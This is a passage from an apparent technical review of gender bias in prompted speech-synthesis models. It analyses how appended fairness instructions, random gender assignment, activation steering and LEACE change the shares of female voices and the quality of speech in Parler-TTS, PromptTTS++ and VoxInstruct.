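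Of the 25 pairs of models and occupations, eight moved closer to parity, eight moved further away and nine stayed at the same distance, including three that flipped from all men to all women. Ten images are too few to draw conclusions from the smaller changes, but chance can't explain a change from no women to ten.

Asking for diversity "across the batch" has the same problem as asking for diverse voices. In the code that Raza and colleagues published, each call sends the prompt on its own and saves one picture. The request can still affect the pictures, for example by making the model draw a woman every time.

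*DebiasPI* (2025) instead includes a prompt that tells the model to select an attribute from a list and report its selection. A second prompt also gives the distribution to follow. Neither prompt would transfer easily to Parler-TTS, which has no separate step for selecting a gender and no way to report one.

Many recent image systems use a language model to interpret the user's prompt under standing instructions from the developer. Park, An and colleagues (2025) added a fairness instruction to these in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*. Their bias score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the pictures depart from an even distribution of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. On simple occupation prompts, a fixed fairness instruction raised the bias score from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA1.5.

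In their own method, the language model looks for likely stereotypes in each request and writes a new instruction for that request. This lowered the scores to 0.804 and 0.746, an improvement that still leaves most of the imbalance in place. The method also requires a language model that can reason about the request, but Parler-TTS uses its language model only to encode the prompt.

An appended instruction does little to change how a model portrays men and women, even when the prompt states the person's gender. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, found that four image models tended to show men doing a job and women posing for the camera. An instruction of the kind Bansal and colleagues introduced removed only 14 to 18 per cent of the occupation-dependent part of this gap. Chakraborty and colleagues also warn that if a measure lets opposite biases cancel out,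 a reversed stereotype can look like the removal of bias.

### "The speaker's gender is unspecified"

Chen and colleagues ran the largest and most recent test of an added instruction for speech. They used the instruction as a comparison for their own correction, which adjusts the model's internal representation of the prompt. They appended "The speaker's gender is unspecified; do not infer it from occupation or persona" to 12,800 prompts and ran them through four models, using the same transcripts and random seeds with and without the instruction.

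The overall female share rose in three models and fell in one. The table also breaks the results down by what the prompt described. "Two kinds" and "three kinds" are prompts that combine two or all three of status, career and personality.

| | Parler-TTS Mini | Parler-TTS Large | PromptTTS++ | VoxInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12,800 prompts | 78.1 → 86.1 | 74.8 → 79.5 | 27.3 → 38.9 | 61.5 → 56.8 |
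| Status (100) | 82.0 → 76.0 | 53.0 → 62.0 | 0.0 → 4.0 | 58.0 → 45.0 |
| Career (2,600) | 79.4 → 85.1 | 88.5 → 92.9 | 53.2 → 77.8 | 61.4 → 67.9 |
| Personality (3,900) | 76.9 → 88.1 | 85.7 → 84.6 | 19.0 → 39.5 | 65.2 → 65.7 |
| Two kinds (3,100) | 78.8 → 85.3 | 64.0 → 72.2 | 24.1 → 26.8 | 62.2 → 50.5 |
| Three kinds (3,100) | 77.7 → 85.5 | 61.3 → 69.8 | 20.1 → 18.8 | 56.3 → 43.1 |

The instruction strengthened an existing lean toward female voices in both Parler-TTS models. The number of male voices fell by more than a third in Mini and by almost a fifth in Large. With this many prompts, the uncertainty in each overall share is less than a percentage point, so the shifts are too large to be due to chance.

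PromptTTS++'s overall female share rose almost 12 points towards parity, but this overstates the improvement. About five of those points came from career prompts, which had been close to parity on average and went from 53.2 to 77.8 per cent female. Most of the rest came from personality prompts, where the rise was welcome. When Chen and colleagues give the five groups equal weight, the average distance from parity hardly changes, at 28.0 points before and 27.7 after.

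Even the career result can be read two ways, because PromptTTS++ splits careers so sharply by gender. The share of women's voices couldn't rise in careers that already got only women's voices, so the increase must have come from the others. If electricians went from almost no women's voices to about half, that career became more balanced even though the average got worse. Without separate figures for each career, we can't tell how often this happened.

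VoxInstruct is the only one of the four models in which the instruction made male voices more common overall. With the instruction, prompts containing two kinds of description produced almost exactly equal shares of male and female voices. Prompts containing three kinds went from 56.3 to 43.1 per cent female, ending slightly further from parity than they started. Prompts about careers also moved further from parity, even though the instruction specifically mentions careers as something to ignore.

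The instruction also made VoxInstruct much harder to understand. Chen and colleagues automatically transcribed the speech from 500 of the prompts and compared it with the intended text. The word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a fraction of the words in the text) rose from 0.32 to 0.53. One possible reason is that VoxInstruct encodes the style and content prompts together and may have read parts of the instruction aloud, though the published averages can't confirm this. Speech with about one error for every two words is of little use, even if the genders are balanced.

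The effect on speech quality varied as much as the effect on gender. In Parler-TTS Large, the error rate rose from 0.25 to 0.32 and an automatic naturalness rating fell from 3.54 to 3.28. In Parler-TTS Mini, the error rate fell from 0.18 to 0.13 and the naturalness rating improved slightly. PromptTTS++ made almost no errors either way.

This test used only one wording of the instruction. Chen and colleagues tuned the strength of their own correction on 500 separate prompts, but they report no search for a better instruction. A different wording might have worked better in some of these models, though Kuan and Lee's results give little reason to expect that one wording would suit them all.

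### The three wordings compared

In the next table, the female share and the distance from parity for the first two wordings are averages over the 27 occupations, most of which are women's jobs. For the third wording, the share covers all 12,800 prompts and the distance is the average over the five prompt groups. Changes within a row are therefore more meaningful than comparisons between the third wording and the other two.

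The female share rose in 11 of the 12 tests, including those on models that already produced mostly women's voices. The distance from parity fell in three tests. The fall was large for Mini v0.1, but small enough for PromptTTS++ and VoxInstruct that chance may explain it.

| Wording | Model | Female share (%) | Change (points) | Distance from parity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "can be male or female" | Large v1 | 79.1 → 91.4 | +12.3 | 35.4 → 41.4 |
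| | Mini v1 | 81.7 → 95.5 | +13.8 | 31.7 → 45.5 |
| | Mini v0.1 | 36.4 → 95.8 | +59.4 | 23.5 → 45.8 |
| | Mini Expresso | 69.9 → 98.4 | +28.5 | 24.9 → 48.4 |
| "irrespective of their gender" | Large v1 | 79.1 → 97.7 | +18.6 | 35.4 → 47.7 |
| | Mini v1 | 81.7 → 90.5 | +8.8 | 31.7 → 40.5 |
| | Mini v0.1 | 36.4 → 41.7 | +5.3 | 23.5 → 11.5 |
| | Mini Expresso | 69.9 → 77.6 | +7.7 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| "gender is unspecified" | Parler-TTS Mini | 78.1 → 86.1 | +8.0 | 29.0 → 34.0 |
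| | Parler-TTS Large | 74.8 → 79.5 | +4.7 | 20.5 → 26.3 |
| | PromptTTS++ | 27.3 → 38.9 | +11.6 | 28.0 → 27.7 |
| | VoxInstruct | 61.5 → 56.8 | −4.7 | 10.6 → 9.2 |

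## Why the instructions misfire and do not carry over between models

A person who reads "this occupation can be male or female" understands that either gender is acceptable. Parler-TTS had little chance to learn this, because its training data pairs recordings with descriptions and contains no requests. That mismatch is probably one reason the instructions misfire. No study has tested the causes directly, so the explanations below are hypotheses, some much better supported than others.

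### Descriptions instead of requests

Lyth and King had no human-written descriptions for their 45,000 hours of audiobooks, so they generated them. The datasets already had gender labels predicted by a model. Software added labels for each recording's accent, pitch, variation in pitch, speaking rate, background noise and reverberation, with each numerical measurement converted to one of seven phrases, such as "very fast". A language model then turned these labels into a sentence, for example "a woman with a deep voice speaking slowly and somewhat monotonously", followed by her accent and the acoustics of the room.

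Hugging Face's *Data-Speech*, the toolkit used to prepare training data for Parler-TTS, uses the same method, although its accent classifier is still only planned.

The keywords don't include jobs, personalities or social values, so "Act like a nurse" is an unfamiliar kind of prompt even without an added instruction. The instruction "paying attention to diversity" doesn't correspond to any property of a recording that the model learned to reproduce.

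Gender words, by contrast, have a very consistent meaning in this data. Each description covers one recording of one person, so the word "female" comes with a woman's voice unless the label is wrong. Pitch words don't indicate gender, because *Data-Speech* compares each speaker's pitch only with other speakers of the same gender. A "low-pitched" woman may well have a higher voice than a "high-pitched" man. The example description in Hugging Face's *Parler-TTS Mini v0.1* marks the speaker's gender three times, with "female", "her" and "She".

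If nearly every training description states the gender, the model has little need to learn how common men's and women's voices are. This may explain why the default shares of 12 and 76 per cent are both so far from the 44 per cent of training speech that came from women. Training on many descriptions that omit the gender would require the model to learn these proportions. One could test this by deleting the gender from a tenth of the descriptions, retraining, and checking whether the default share moves towards 44 per cent.

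VoxInstruct has the different problem of separating the words to speak from the description of the voice, because it learned from free-form instructions that contain both. Searching Chen and colleagues' transcripts for words such as "unspecified" would quickly show whether it read parts of the "gender is unspecified" instruction aloud.

### Whether "female" works as a label

When the instruction includes "recognizing that this occupation can be male or female", the speech generator may respond to "female" as a label for the voice, whatever the rest of the sentence means. The training data suggests this hypothesis.

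The results for the three Mini models fit this well. With that wording, every job had a female share of at least 92 per cent, close to the 94 per cent accuracy that Lyth and King measured when a description stated the gender. The Mini models behaved much as if the prompt had asked for a woman. Kuan and Lee's other two wordings contain neither "male" nor "female", and they left large differences between jobs. With "irrespective of their gender", for example, the female share in Mini v0.1 still ranged from 19 to 78 per cent.

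But the phrase also contains "male", and the hypothesis doesn't explain why "female" would have the stronger effect. The later word may have more influence. Reversing the order to "female or male" would test this. If word order is the cause, the Mini models should switch to mostly men's voices. If they still produce almost only women's, then either "female" has a stronger effect than "male" or some other part of the phrase is responsible. Trying "can be male" and "can be female" separately would help distinguish between these two explanations. Nobody seems to have published any of these tests, though each would need only a few hundred recordings.

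Large v1's results are harder to explain. With the same wording, "barber" reached only 58.6 per cent female, and "midwife" became less female than before. "Irrespective of their gender", which names neither gender, pushed Large v1 further towards women than "male or female" did. A literal label can therefore explain the effect of at most one wording, and only in some models.

It is also unclear whether "female" would still act as a label after "not" or "do not". The instruction in Chen and colleagues' October experiment includes "do not infer it" but mentions neither men nor women, so it doesn't test this.

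Negation does occur in this kind of description, as in an example for Mini v1 on Hugging Face that describes a recording with almost no background noise. But nothing in the keyword "female" would lead a language model to write that the speaker isn't a man. If adding "not a female voice" made female voices more common, that would be strong evidence for the label hypothesis.

### The effect of any extra words

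Adding words can change the voice even if the model makes nothing of their meaning. Part of the reason lies in cross-attention, the step in which Parler-TTS's generator mixes the encoder's vectors. The generator gives each vector a score *s* for its relevance at that moment and converts the scores into weights:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The weights always add up to one, so every new vector takes weight from the others. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word has one vector and all the scores are equal. "Nurse" then has a weight of 25 per cent in "Act like a nurse", and adding the four words "paying attention to diversity" reduces it to 12.5 per cent. Real scores are not equal, and the new words also alter the vector for "nurse", so the actual effect could be larger, smaller or in another direction.

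In Kuan and Lee's control groups, even sentences about scenery produced very different shares of female voices, which shows that the models are sensitive to irrelevant text. But those sentences replaced the whole style prompt rather than adding to it. The closest thing to an irrelevant addition is the change from "Act like a person" to an "ordinary", "average" or "regular" person.

In Mini v1, these adjectives raised the female share by 19 to 24 points. The diversity instruction raised it by an average of 21 points in the men's jobs, so almost any extra words might have had the same effect there. In Large v1, the adjectives lowered the share by 12 to 20 points, while the diversity instruction raised it in the men's jobs. Extra length alone is therefore a poor explanation for the Large v1 results. The comparison isn't exact, though, because "person" started at 92.6 per cent and had little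 room to rise.

The explanation is weakest for "can be male or female" in Mini v0.1. Without an added instruction, the highest figure for any prompt in that model was 86.6 per cent, for "midwife", and none of the scenery sentences exceeded 34.2 per cent. With the instruction, the average across all 27 jobs was 95.8 per cent, which must be partly due to its particular words.

None of the speech experiments included a proper control, which would be an irrelevant phrase of the same length, such as "paying attention to punctuality".

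One such phrase wouldn't be enough, because it might have an odd effect of its own. With twenty, a researcher could see how much the female share usually changes when the prompt gets longer. If the diversity instruction had a larger effect than all twenty, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 21.

### Cues that change each other

An instruction could also fail because its effect depends on the rest of the prompt. In *The Binding Effect*, Chen and colleagues studied how descriptions of career, status and personality combine. They chose the two most female-leaning and two most male-leaning careers from their first round of tests, did the same for personality traits, and added high and low status. They combined these into 32 pairs and 32 triples, with 100 recordings of each.

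They measure the interaction between two cues in log-odds, written *L*:

interaction = *L*(both cues) − [*L*(first cue) + *L*(second cue)]

In Parler-TTS Large, for example, prompts describing low status produced a female voice 25 per cent of the time, while prompts with female-leaning careers did so 99 per cent of the time. Prompts with both produced a female voice 62 per cent of the time.

*L*(low status) = ln(0.25 / 0.75) = −1.10

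*L*(career) = ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60

*L*(both) = ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

Interaction = 0.49 − (−1.10 + 4.60) = −3.01

If the cues had simply added up, their total of 3.50 would have produced a female share of 97 per cent. The actual share was 35 percentage points lower, so low status had much more influence when combined with these careers than the sum predicts.

However, the sum counts Parler-TTS Large's default lean towards women twice. Subtracting it once, using Kuan and Lee's default of 75.7 per cent, gives an expected share of 91 per cent and an interaction of −1.87. Using their figure of 92.6 per cent for "person" instead gives an expected share of 73 per cent and an interaction of −0.48. Most of the apparent interaction could therefore come from the choice of baseline.

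The choice of cues also exaggerates some interactions. A career that looks extreme in one round of testing tends to look slightly less extreme in the next, which makes combinations of cues seem weaker than the sum of their separate effects.

Chen and colleagues describe three patterns. In one, found in VoxInstruct, the effects of the cues roughly add up, and no interaction differs significantly from zero. This finding again assumes that 50 per cent of voices are female by default. Low status alone gave 37 per cent female voices. Adding a female-leaning career raised the share to 73 per cent, close to the 70 per cent the formula predicts. If VoxInstruct's default is nearer 70 per cent, as its averages for careers and traits suggest, the prediction falls to about 50 per cent, and the career would have cancelled most of the effect of status. Chen and colleagues don't report the model's default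 share, so either reading is possible.

In PromptTTS++, one cue can override another. "Nurse" alone produced a female voice 99 per cent of the time, but describing the nurse as high-status and reckless reduced this to 17 per cent. The table shows the percentage of female voices for the most female-leaning careers when the prompt also mentions status, a trait or both.

| PromptTTS++ | No trait | Male-leaning trait | Female-leaning trait |
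|---|---|---|---|
| No status | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| High status | 40 | 17 | 100 |
| Low status | 69 | 100 | 100 |

The 17 per cent in the table is an average over two careers and two traits. The published figure for the reckless nurse is exactly the same, so it may also be that average rather than a separate result.

Chen and colleagues conclude that male-leaning cues systematically override the others, but the table only partly supports this. PromptTTS++ clearly responds to combinations of cues, but in a more complicated way. A male-leaning trait has no effect on these careers unless the prompt also mentions status. Adding the trait makes male voices more common when the prompt mentions high status, but eliminates them when it mentions low status. Two male-leaning cues can also produce more female voices together than either does alone. High status alone gave no female voices and the male-leaning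 careers alone gave almost none, but the combination gave 20 per cent.

Chen and colleagues call the pattern in Parler-TTS saturation. A female-leaning career and a female-leaning trait each produced almost only female voices, so adding the second cue could not increase the effect. The interactions between the two cues were very large, at −6.76 in the large model and −7.68 in the small one.

Much of this comes from the arithmetic. The log-odds for each single cue appear to be capped at 4.60, the value for 99 per cent, so the two add up to about 9.2. Even if every recording of the combined prompt had a female voice, its log-odds would also be capped at 4.60, making the interaction −4.60. The cap can't explain the rest, because the combined prompts gave only 92 per cent female voices in the large model and 82 per cent in the small one. Adding a second female-leaning cue made male voices more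 common than they were with either cue alone.

These results matter for added instructions because an instruction is one more cue. If it shifted the log-odds of a female voice by the same amount for every job, it could not bring both plumbers and nurses to parity. To do that, its effect has to depend on the job, raising the female share for plumbers and lowering it for nurses.

In Mini v0.1, the "irrespective" wording raised the log-odds for "plumber" by 1.7 and lowered those for "nurse" by 0.5. Comparing two shifts in the same model avoids the problem with the default, because the default cancels out. The interaction between wording and occupation helped here, but it is not guaranteed to help in other cases.

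Adding cues to a prompt can also change an instruction's effect. In VoxInstruct, "the speaker's gender is unspecified" made female voices more common when the prompt described only a career, and less common when it also described status and personality. Chen and colleagues published averages for these groups of prompts but not for particular combinations of cues. Testing each instruction with the same combinations of careers, personality traits and levels of status would show which cues change its effect.

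### Stereotypes in the text encoder

Parler-TTS's training descriptions don't mention nurses or plumbers, so the model's associations with those words must come from elsewhere, most likely the text encoder. The encoder was trained on large amounts of written text, in which some jobs appear more often with women and others with men. If its vector for "nurse" resembles its vector for "woman", a generator that learned to respond to "woman" may respond similarly to "nurse".

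In *The Binding Effect*, Chen and colleagues looked for such resemblances in three encoders. They measured how similar each word's vector was to the vectors for a set of female words, using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. They then subtracted the word's average similarity to a set of male words and standardized the results. A positive score means a group of words is closer to the female set than to the male set.

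The table compares the scores for female-leaning, mixed and male-leaning careers with the female shares in the models' speech.

| Encoder and speech model | Encoder score: female-leaning / mixed / male-leaning | Female share in speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, PromptTTS++ | 1.67 / −0.48 / −1.71 | 100 / 45 / 3 |
| mT5, VoxInstruct | 0.58 / −0.90 / 0.36 | 73 / 71 / 70 |
| Flan-T5, Parler-TTS Large | 1.65 / 0.45 / 4.16 | 99 / 98 / 77 |
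| Flan-T5, Parler-TTS Mini | 1.65 / 0.45 / 4.16 | 96 / 88 / 63 |

BERT's scores rank the careers in the same order as PromptTTS++'s speech does. High status has by far the most male score, −5.06, and PromptTTS++ gave no female voices for it. All five personality dimensions also have negative scores, and PromptTTS++ gave mostly male voices for each.

Flan-T5's scores don't match Parler-TTS's speech. The male-leaning careers score highest for closeness to female words, at 4.16, yet they have the lowest female share in both models. mT5 scores the mixed careers below both other groups, but the three groups barely differ in VoxInstruct's speech. mT5's scores fit better on status, where low status is more male than high status in both the scores and VoxInstruct's speech.

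The career groups match PromptTTS++'s sharp split much better than they match the other models. This doesn't create the agreement with BERT, which is measured separately, but it provides a clearer pattern to compare with BERT.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the bias is "fundamentally a downstream manifestation of text-level representations". Their scores support this for one of the three encoders. They also blame the training data, noting that the trait "expressive" occurs 15 per cent more often with male speakers in PromptTTS++'s corpus. But that example doesn't show that the training data influenced the speech, because "expressive" gave a female voice 25 per cent of the time, the highest share among the five traits for which they give separate figures.

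The encoder could still be a source of the bias, despite the poor match for Flan-T5. Cosine similarity takes in every dimension of a vector, but the generator may use only a few of them to set the speaker's gender. "Plumber" could be close to female words overall and still resemble "man" in those few dimensions.

A better test would use the difference between the encoder's vectors for prompts such as "a man speaking" and "a woman speaking". Researchers could place the occupations from Kuan and Lee's study along that line and check whether their positions predict the female shares. If they did, the encoder would be a likely source of the bias; otherwise, how the generator uses the vectors would deserve more attention. Training the same generator with two different encoders would be more conclusive, but far more expensive.

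### Why results differ between models

Instructions fail to carry over between models partly because the models have different default shares of female voices. If an instruction raised the log-odds of a female voice by 1 in every model, a prompt at the default share would go from 12 to 27 per cent female in Mini v0.1, which is closer to parity, but from 76 to 89 per cent in Large v1, which is further away.

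Different defaults can't explain everything, however, because the diversity instruction made women's voices more common in nearly every job in Mini v1 but less common in most of the women's jobs in Mini v0.1.

These two models look like a natural experiment. Kuan and Lee list them at the same size, and their training speech has almost the same gender mix, yet their defaults are opposite. The obvious difference is that Mini v1 was trained on more than four times as much speech.

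The two models differ more in size than Kuan and Lee's figures suggest. Hugging Face's *Parler-TTS*, an overview of the released models, also lists 880 million parameters for Mini v1, but Hugging Face's page for Mini v0.1 lists about 600 million.

They probably use different text encoders as well. *The Binding Effect*, by Chen and colleagues, lists Flan-T5-large for the 880-million-parameter model. A configuration file on Hugging Face, apparently from a copy of Mini Expresso, lists the smaller Flan-T5-base. Mini Expresso was developed from Mini v0.1, so Mini v0.1 presumably has the smaller encoder too, which would account for much of the gap in size. The opposite defaults could therefore come from the data, the encoder, the size or some combination of these.

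Two other pairs make cleaner comparisons. Large v1 and Mini v1 appear to share their training data and text encoder, and differ mainly in generator size. Mini Expresso is Mini v0.1 with further training. AlphaNeural's *Parler-TTS Mini* describes the data for that training as coming from four speakers, two men and two women.

The two models in each pair respond differently, so a shared encoder and shared data don't guarantee the same response. In the March experiment, a description of low status produced a female voice 25 per cent of the time in the large model and 75 per cent in the small one. Among the added instructions, "irrespective of their gender" produced the most female voices in Large v1, while "can be male or female" produced the most in Mini v1.

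Fine-tuning on four speakers also changed the model's response. With "irrespective of their gender", voices for the men's jobs averaged 39 per cent female in Mini v0.1 and 71 per cent in the fine-tuned Mini Expresso. Much of this gap existed without the instruction, but a developer who found the wording useful in the original model would still have to test it again after fine-tuning.

Another way to compare two models is to rank the ten men's jobs in each by how far an instruction moved their log-odds, then check whether the orders match. A rank correlation of 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite orders. The table covers only two of the wordings because the third, "can be male or female", brought nearly every job in the Mini models so close to 100 per cent that the order would mean little.

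| Models | Main known differences | Diversity instruction | "Irrespective of their gender" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large v1 and Mini v1 | Size of the generator | 0.75 | −0.04 |
| Mini v0.1 and Mini Expresso | Further training on four speakers | −0.31 | 0.84 |
| Mini v1 and Mini v0.1 | Training data, size, probably encoder | −0.12 | −0.07 |

With only ten jobs, a correlation must reach about 0.65 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. By that standard, the responses of each closely related pair of models correlate under one of the two wordings, while those of Mini v1 and Mini v0.1 correlate under neither. The low correlations are less informative, because the diversity instruction barely moved the men's jobs in Mini v0.1, making their order mostly noise, and many jobs in Large v1 ended near 100 per cent with the other wording. But the two high correlations suggest that related models can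 inherit a similar response to particular combinations of words.

PromptTTS++ and VoxInstruct differ from Parler-TTS in almost every respect, including the encoder, the generator, the training descriptions and how the prompt reaches the generator. Nobody can say which difference explains why the "gender is unspecified" instruction raised the overall female share in three models but lowered it in VoxInstruct.

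Some of the variation between models may even come from chance events during training. If the training descriptions nearly always state a gender, they do little to determine what a model does when a prompt leaves it out. Two copies of the same model, trained on the same data from different random starting points, might then end up with different defaults and respond differently to an added phrase. Training a small Parler-TTS several times would show how much of the difference between models chance could explain.

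## Corrections that do not rely on the model understanding an instruction

Parler-TTS handles requests for diversity badly, but it nearly always produces a woman's voice when the description says "female". Software outside the model can therefore correct for gender bias by choosing a gender at random and writing it into the style prompt. Another option is to alter the vectors that the text encoder passes to the speech generator.

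### Choosing "male" or "female" at random

When a user leaves the gender open, a few lines of code can flip a coin and turn "Act like a nurse" into "Act like a male nurse" or "Act like a female nurse". The result depends on how often the model obeys the added word. If *f* is the probability that a request for a woman produces a female voice, and *m* is the probability that a request for a man produces a male one, then a fair coin gives

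female share = ½*f* + ½(1 − *m*) = ½ + ½(*f* − *m*)

Only the difference between *f* and *m* matters, so a model that got one request in ten wrong for each gender would still be at parity.

Lin and colleagues measured how often seven systems produced the requested gender, using 3,000 recordings per gender and prompts such as "Speak as a male speaker". Six of the systems, including Large v1 and Mini v1, did so for more than 88 per cent of the requests for each gender. The two rates for each of these systems can differ by at most 12 points, so choosing the requested gender by coin flip would give a female share between 44 and 56 per cent. The seventh, VoxInstruct, produced a man's voice for only 77.6 per cent of the requests for one, so its female share would be between about 55 and 61 per cent.

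*Spark-TTS* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Parler-TTS produced the requested gender 98.1 per cent of the time and VoxInstruct 83.0 per cent. If half of the requests were for each gender, then choosing the gender to request by coin flip would keep each gender's share of the voices within the error rate of 50 per cent. For Parler-TTS, that means between 48 and 52 per cent. Lyth and King measured 94 per cent accuracy for the original design, which gives a wider range of 44 to 56 per cent.

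A developer who knows a model's two rates can also load the coin. Parity requires writing "female" with probability

*q* = (*m* − ½) / (*f* + *m* − 1)

If VoxInstruct obeyed 90 per cent of requests for a woman, for example, *q* would be about 0.41.

The main uncertainty is that none of these accuracy tests combined the gender with an occupation. The word "nurse" might make the model less likely to follow "male", which would lower *m* for that job. But *m* would have to fall a lot to weaken the correction much. If "male nurse" produced a man only 70 per cent of the time and "female nurse" always produced a woman, 65 per cent of the nurses would be women, compared with 99.4 per cent in Large v1 without any correction.

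Requesting a random gender has a further advantage over adding an instruction, because the software can keep track of its earlier requests and use them to balance later ones. If it alternates between "male" and "female", ten recordings will include five requests for each. If the model produced the requested gender 95 per cent of the time in both cases, the number of female voices in ten would have a standard deviation of 0.7, compared with 1.6 if each voice were independently chosen with equal chances of being male or female.

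Nobody seems to have tested choosing a gender at random and stating it in the description as a correction for speech. Kuan and Lee tried only their three added instructions. In their October paper, Chen and colleagues compared steering with an added instruction and with a method of erasing gender information, but not with random choice. This is a serious gap, since random choice takes less work than steering and can be used with any product that accepts a written description, including closed ones.

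Image generation provides a partial precedent. In 2022, OpenAI began applying a technique "at the system level" in its image generator, DALL·E 2, when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure describes users' overall impressions, so it doesn't show whether the images of firefighters and the images of nurses each became balanced.

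A coin flip has drawbacks too. It ignores the content prompt, so it might assign a man's voice to a text that begins "As a mother of three". It also excludes androgynous voices unless the developer adds a third option. It can't make the voices within each gender more varied. All seven systems that Lin and colleagues tested produced a narrower range of voices than real recordings contain when the prompt left gender open. In Parler-TTS, at least, the women's voices would be nearly as varied as the men's. When prompts gave both gender and age, the effective number of distinct voices was about 32 for women and 36 for men in Mini v1, and about 36 for both in Large v1.

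### How steering works

Steering changes how the text encoder represents the style prompt without changing the prompt itself. In their October paper, Chen and colleagues start with pairs of descriptions that differ only in gender, such as "A woman speaking with a warm tone" and "A man speaking with a warm tone". The two descriptions in each pair share the same content prompt.

Chen and colleagues average the encoder's vectors for each description into a single vector, *z*, and subtract the woman's average from the man's. They then take the mean of this difference over all *N* pairs:

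*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ₘₐₙ − *z*_woman)

Anything the two descriptions share, such as the warm tone, largely cancels out. The remaining vector, *d*, points from "woman" towards "man" in that model's internal representation. It comes from 2,500 pairs, but 500 would have done almost as well. With the correction strength held fixed, using fewer pairs changed the final female share by less than one point in every model.

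When a user submits a new prompt, the software adds a multiple of *d* to the vector *h* of every token before the speech generator receives it:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

A positive α pushes the voice towards male and a negative one towards female. An α of 1 shifts the prompt by the average difference between asking for a woman and asking for a man. The encoder and the generator don't change.

PromptTTS++ compresses the whole description into one vector, so the software makes a single addition to it. VoxInstruct generates speech in two stages, each with its own *d* and α.

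To choose α, Chen and colleagues ran 500 prompts through each model at a range of strengths. They split the prompts equally between the same five groups as in their test of the added instruction, and looked for the α with the lowest value of

|*p* − 0.5| + average of |*p*ₛ − 0.5|

where *p* is the overall female share and *p*ₛ is the share in each of the five groups. They rejected any α that gave a whole group voices of only one gender. The second term was supposed to prevent opposite biases from cancelling out, but they report that it never changed which α they selected. With only one strength to adjust, the search could do little except balance the total.

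These are some of the female shares from the search, in per cent:

| α | Parler-TTS Mini | Parler-TTS Large | PromptTTS++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 96.8 | 89.0 | 99.6 |
| −1.0 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 100.0 |
| 0 | 78.6 | 73.4 | 26.2 |
| 1.0 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 0.0 |
| 2.0 | 55.0 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| 2.5 | 53.2 | 44.4 | 0.0 |

PromptTTS++ is extremely sensitive to steering, and a finer search gave a strength of −0.25. Parler-TTS responds weakly. In Parler-TTS Mini, a shift two and a half times the difference between "woman" and "man" still left more than half the voices female, although writing "male" in the prompt produces a male voice nearly every time. This is probably because the word "male" changes some tokens' vectors far more than others, while steering adds the same averaged change to all of them. PromptTTS++ has only one vector, so averaging across tokens does not dilute the change.

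The shift strength chosen for Parler-TTS Mini, 2.5, was the highest tested, so a stronger shift might have worked better. The shift had little effect on VoxInstruct, where the female share stayed between 59.4 and 63.6 per cent across 16 combinations of strengths for its two stages.

### The six-word list

Steering should not override a user who asks for a particular gender. The software therefore switches steering off if the style prompt contains "male", "female", "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl". It matches whole words only, so "fisherman" doesn't count as "man".

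The list misses many ordinary ways of specifying gender. "Mother", "actress", "gentleman", "she" and the plural "women" would all leave steering on. In Parler-TTS, a request for an actress would then be steered towards a male voice as strongly as a request for a plumber. Two of Lin and colleagues' five templates for requesting a man, "Speak so you sound masculine" and "Speak with a voice that has masculine qualities", also contain none of the six words.

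The opposite error is also possible. "Speak like a teacher comforting a lost boy" doesn't specify the teacher's gender, but "boy" would switch steering off. Kuan and Lee's added instruction, "recognizing that this occupation can be male or female", would also switch it off, so a user who combined the two corrections would be left with only the instruction.

A longer list would fix many of these cases, but Chen and colleagues do not report testing prompts that specify gender in words outside the list. The coin flip would need a similar check, and an error there would be more obvious because it might put "male actress" in the prompt.

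### Results on 12,800 prompts

Chen and colleagues fixed the steering strengths and then tested them on 12,800 other prompts. They compared steering to a method called LEACE and to an added instruction, which made the lean towards women worse in both Parler-TTS models.

LEACE removes a concept, here gender, from a set of vectors. After the removal, no linear classifier (one that computes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers) can predict the concept better than it could without the vector. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for the edit that does this while changing the vectors least. However, a nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026), and a speech generator is nonlinear.

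The table gives the overall female share and the average distance from parity across the five groups of prompts.

| | Female share (%): uncorrected | LEACE | Steering | Distance from parity (points): uncorrected | LEACE | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler-TTS Mini | 78.1 | 74.8 | 52.4 | 29.0 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Parler-TTS Large | 74.8 | 75.4 | 51.3 | 20.5 | 24.0 | 14.6 |
| PromptTTS++ | 27.3 | 58.2 | 50.8 | 28.0 | 14.9 | 4.1 |
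| VoxInstruct | 61.5 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 5.6 |

Steering brought the total within three points of parity in three of the models. VoxInstruct improved less, but with this many prompts the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

LEACE helped substantially only in PromptTTS++, where it raised the female share for personality prompts from 19 to 69 per cent but left the share for status prompts at 12 per cent. The results may be weak partly because erasing gender information doesn't move a model towards parity if it already favours one gender when a prompt contains no gender cue, as these models do. The way Chen and colleagues applied LEACE may also have limited its effect. They erased gender from the average of a prompt's vectors, added the resulting change to every token, and in three of the models used only part of the correction. Gender information in individual tokens could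 survive this, so the experiment doesn't test LEACE at its best.

The 12,800 test prompts differed from the 500 used to choose α, but both sets drew on the same templates and descriptive words. The results therefore don't show how well a chosen strength works for a job title that wasn't in the search.

### The cost in speech quality

Chen and colleagues measured naturalness and word errors on the same 500 test prompts they had used to judge the added instruction. They scored naturalness with UTMOS, an automatic rating from 1 to 5.

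| | Naturalness: uncorrected | LEACE | Steering | Word errors (%): uncorrected | LEACE | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler-TTS Mini | 3.83 | 3.85 | 3.81 | 18.3 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
| Parler-TTS Large | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.46 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
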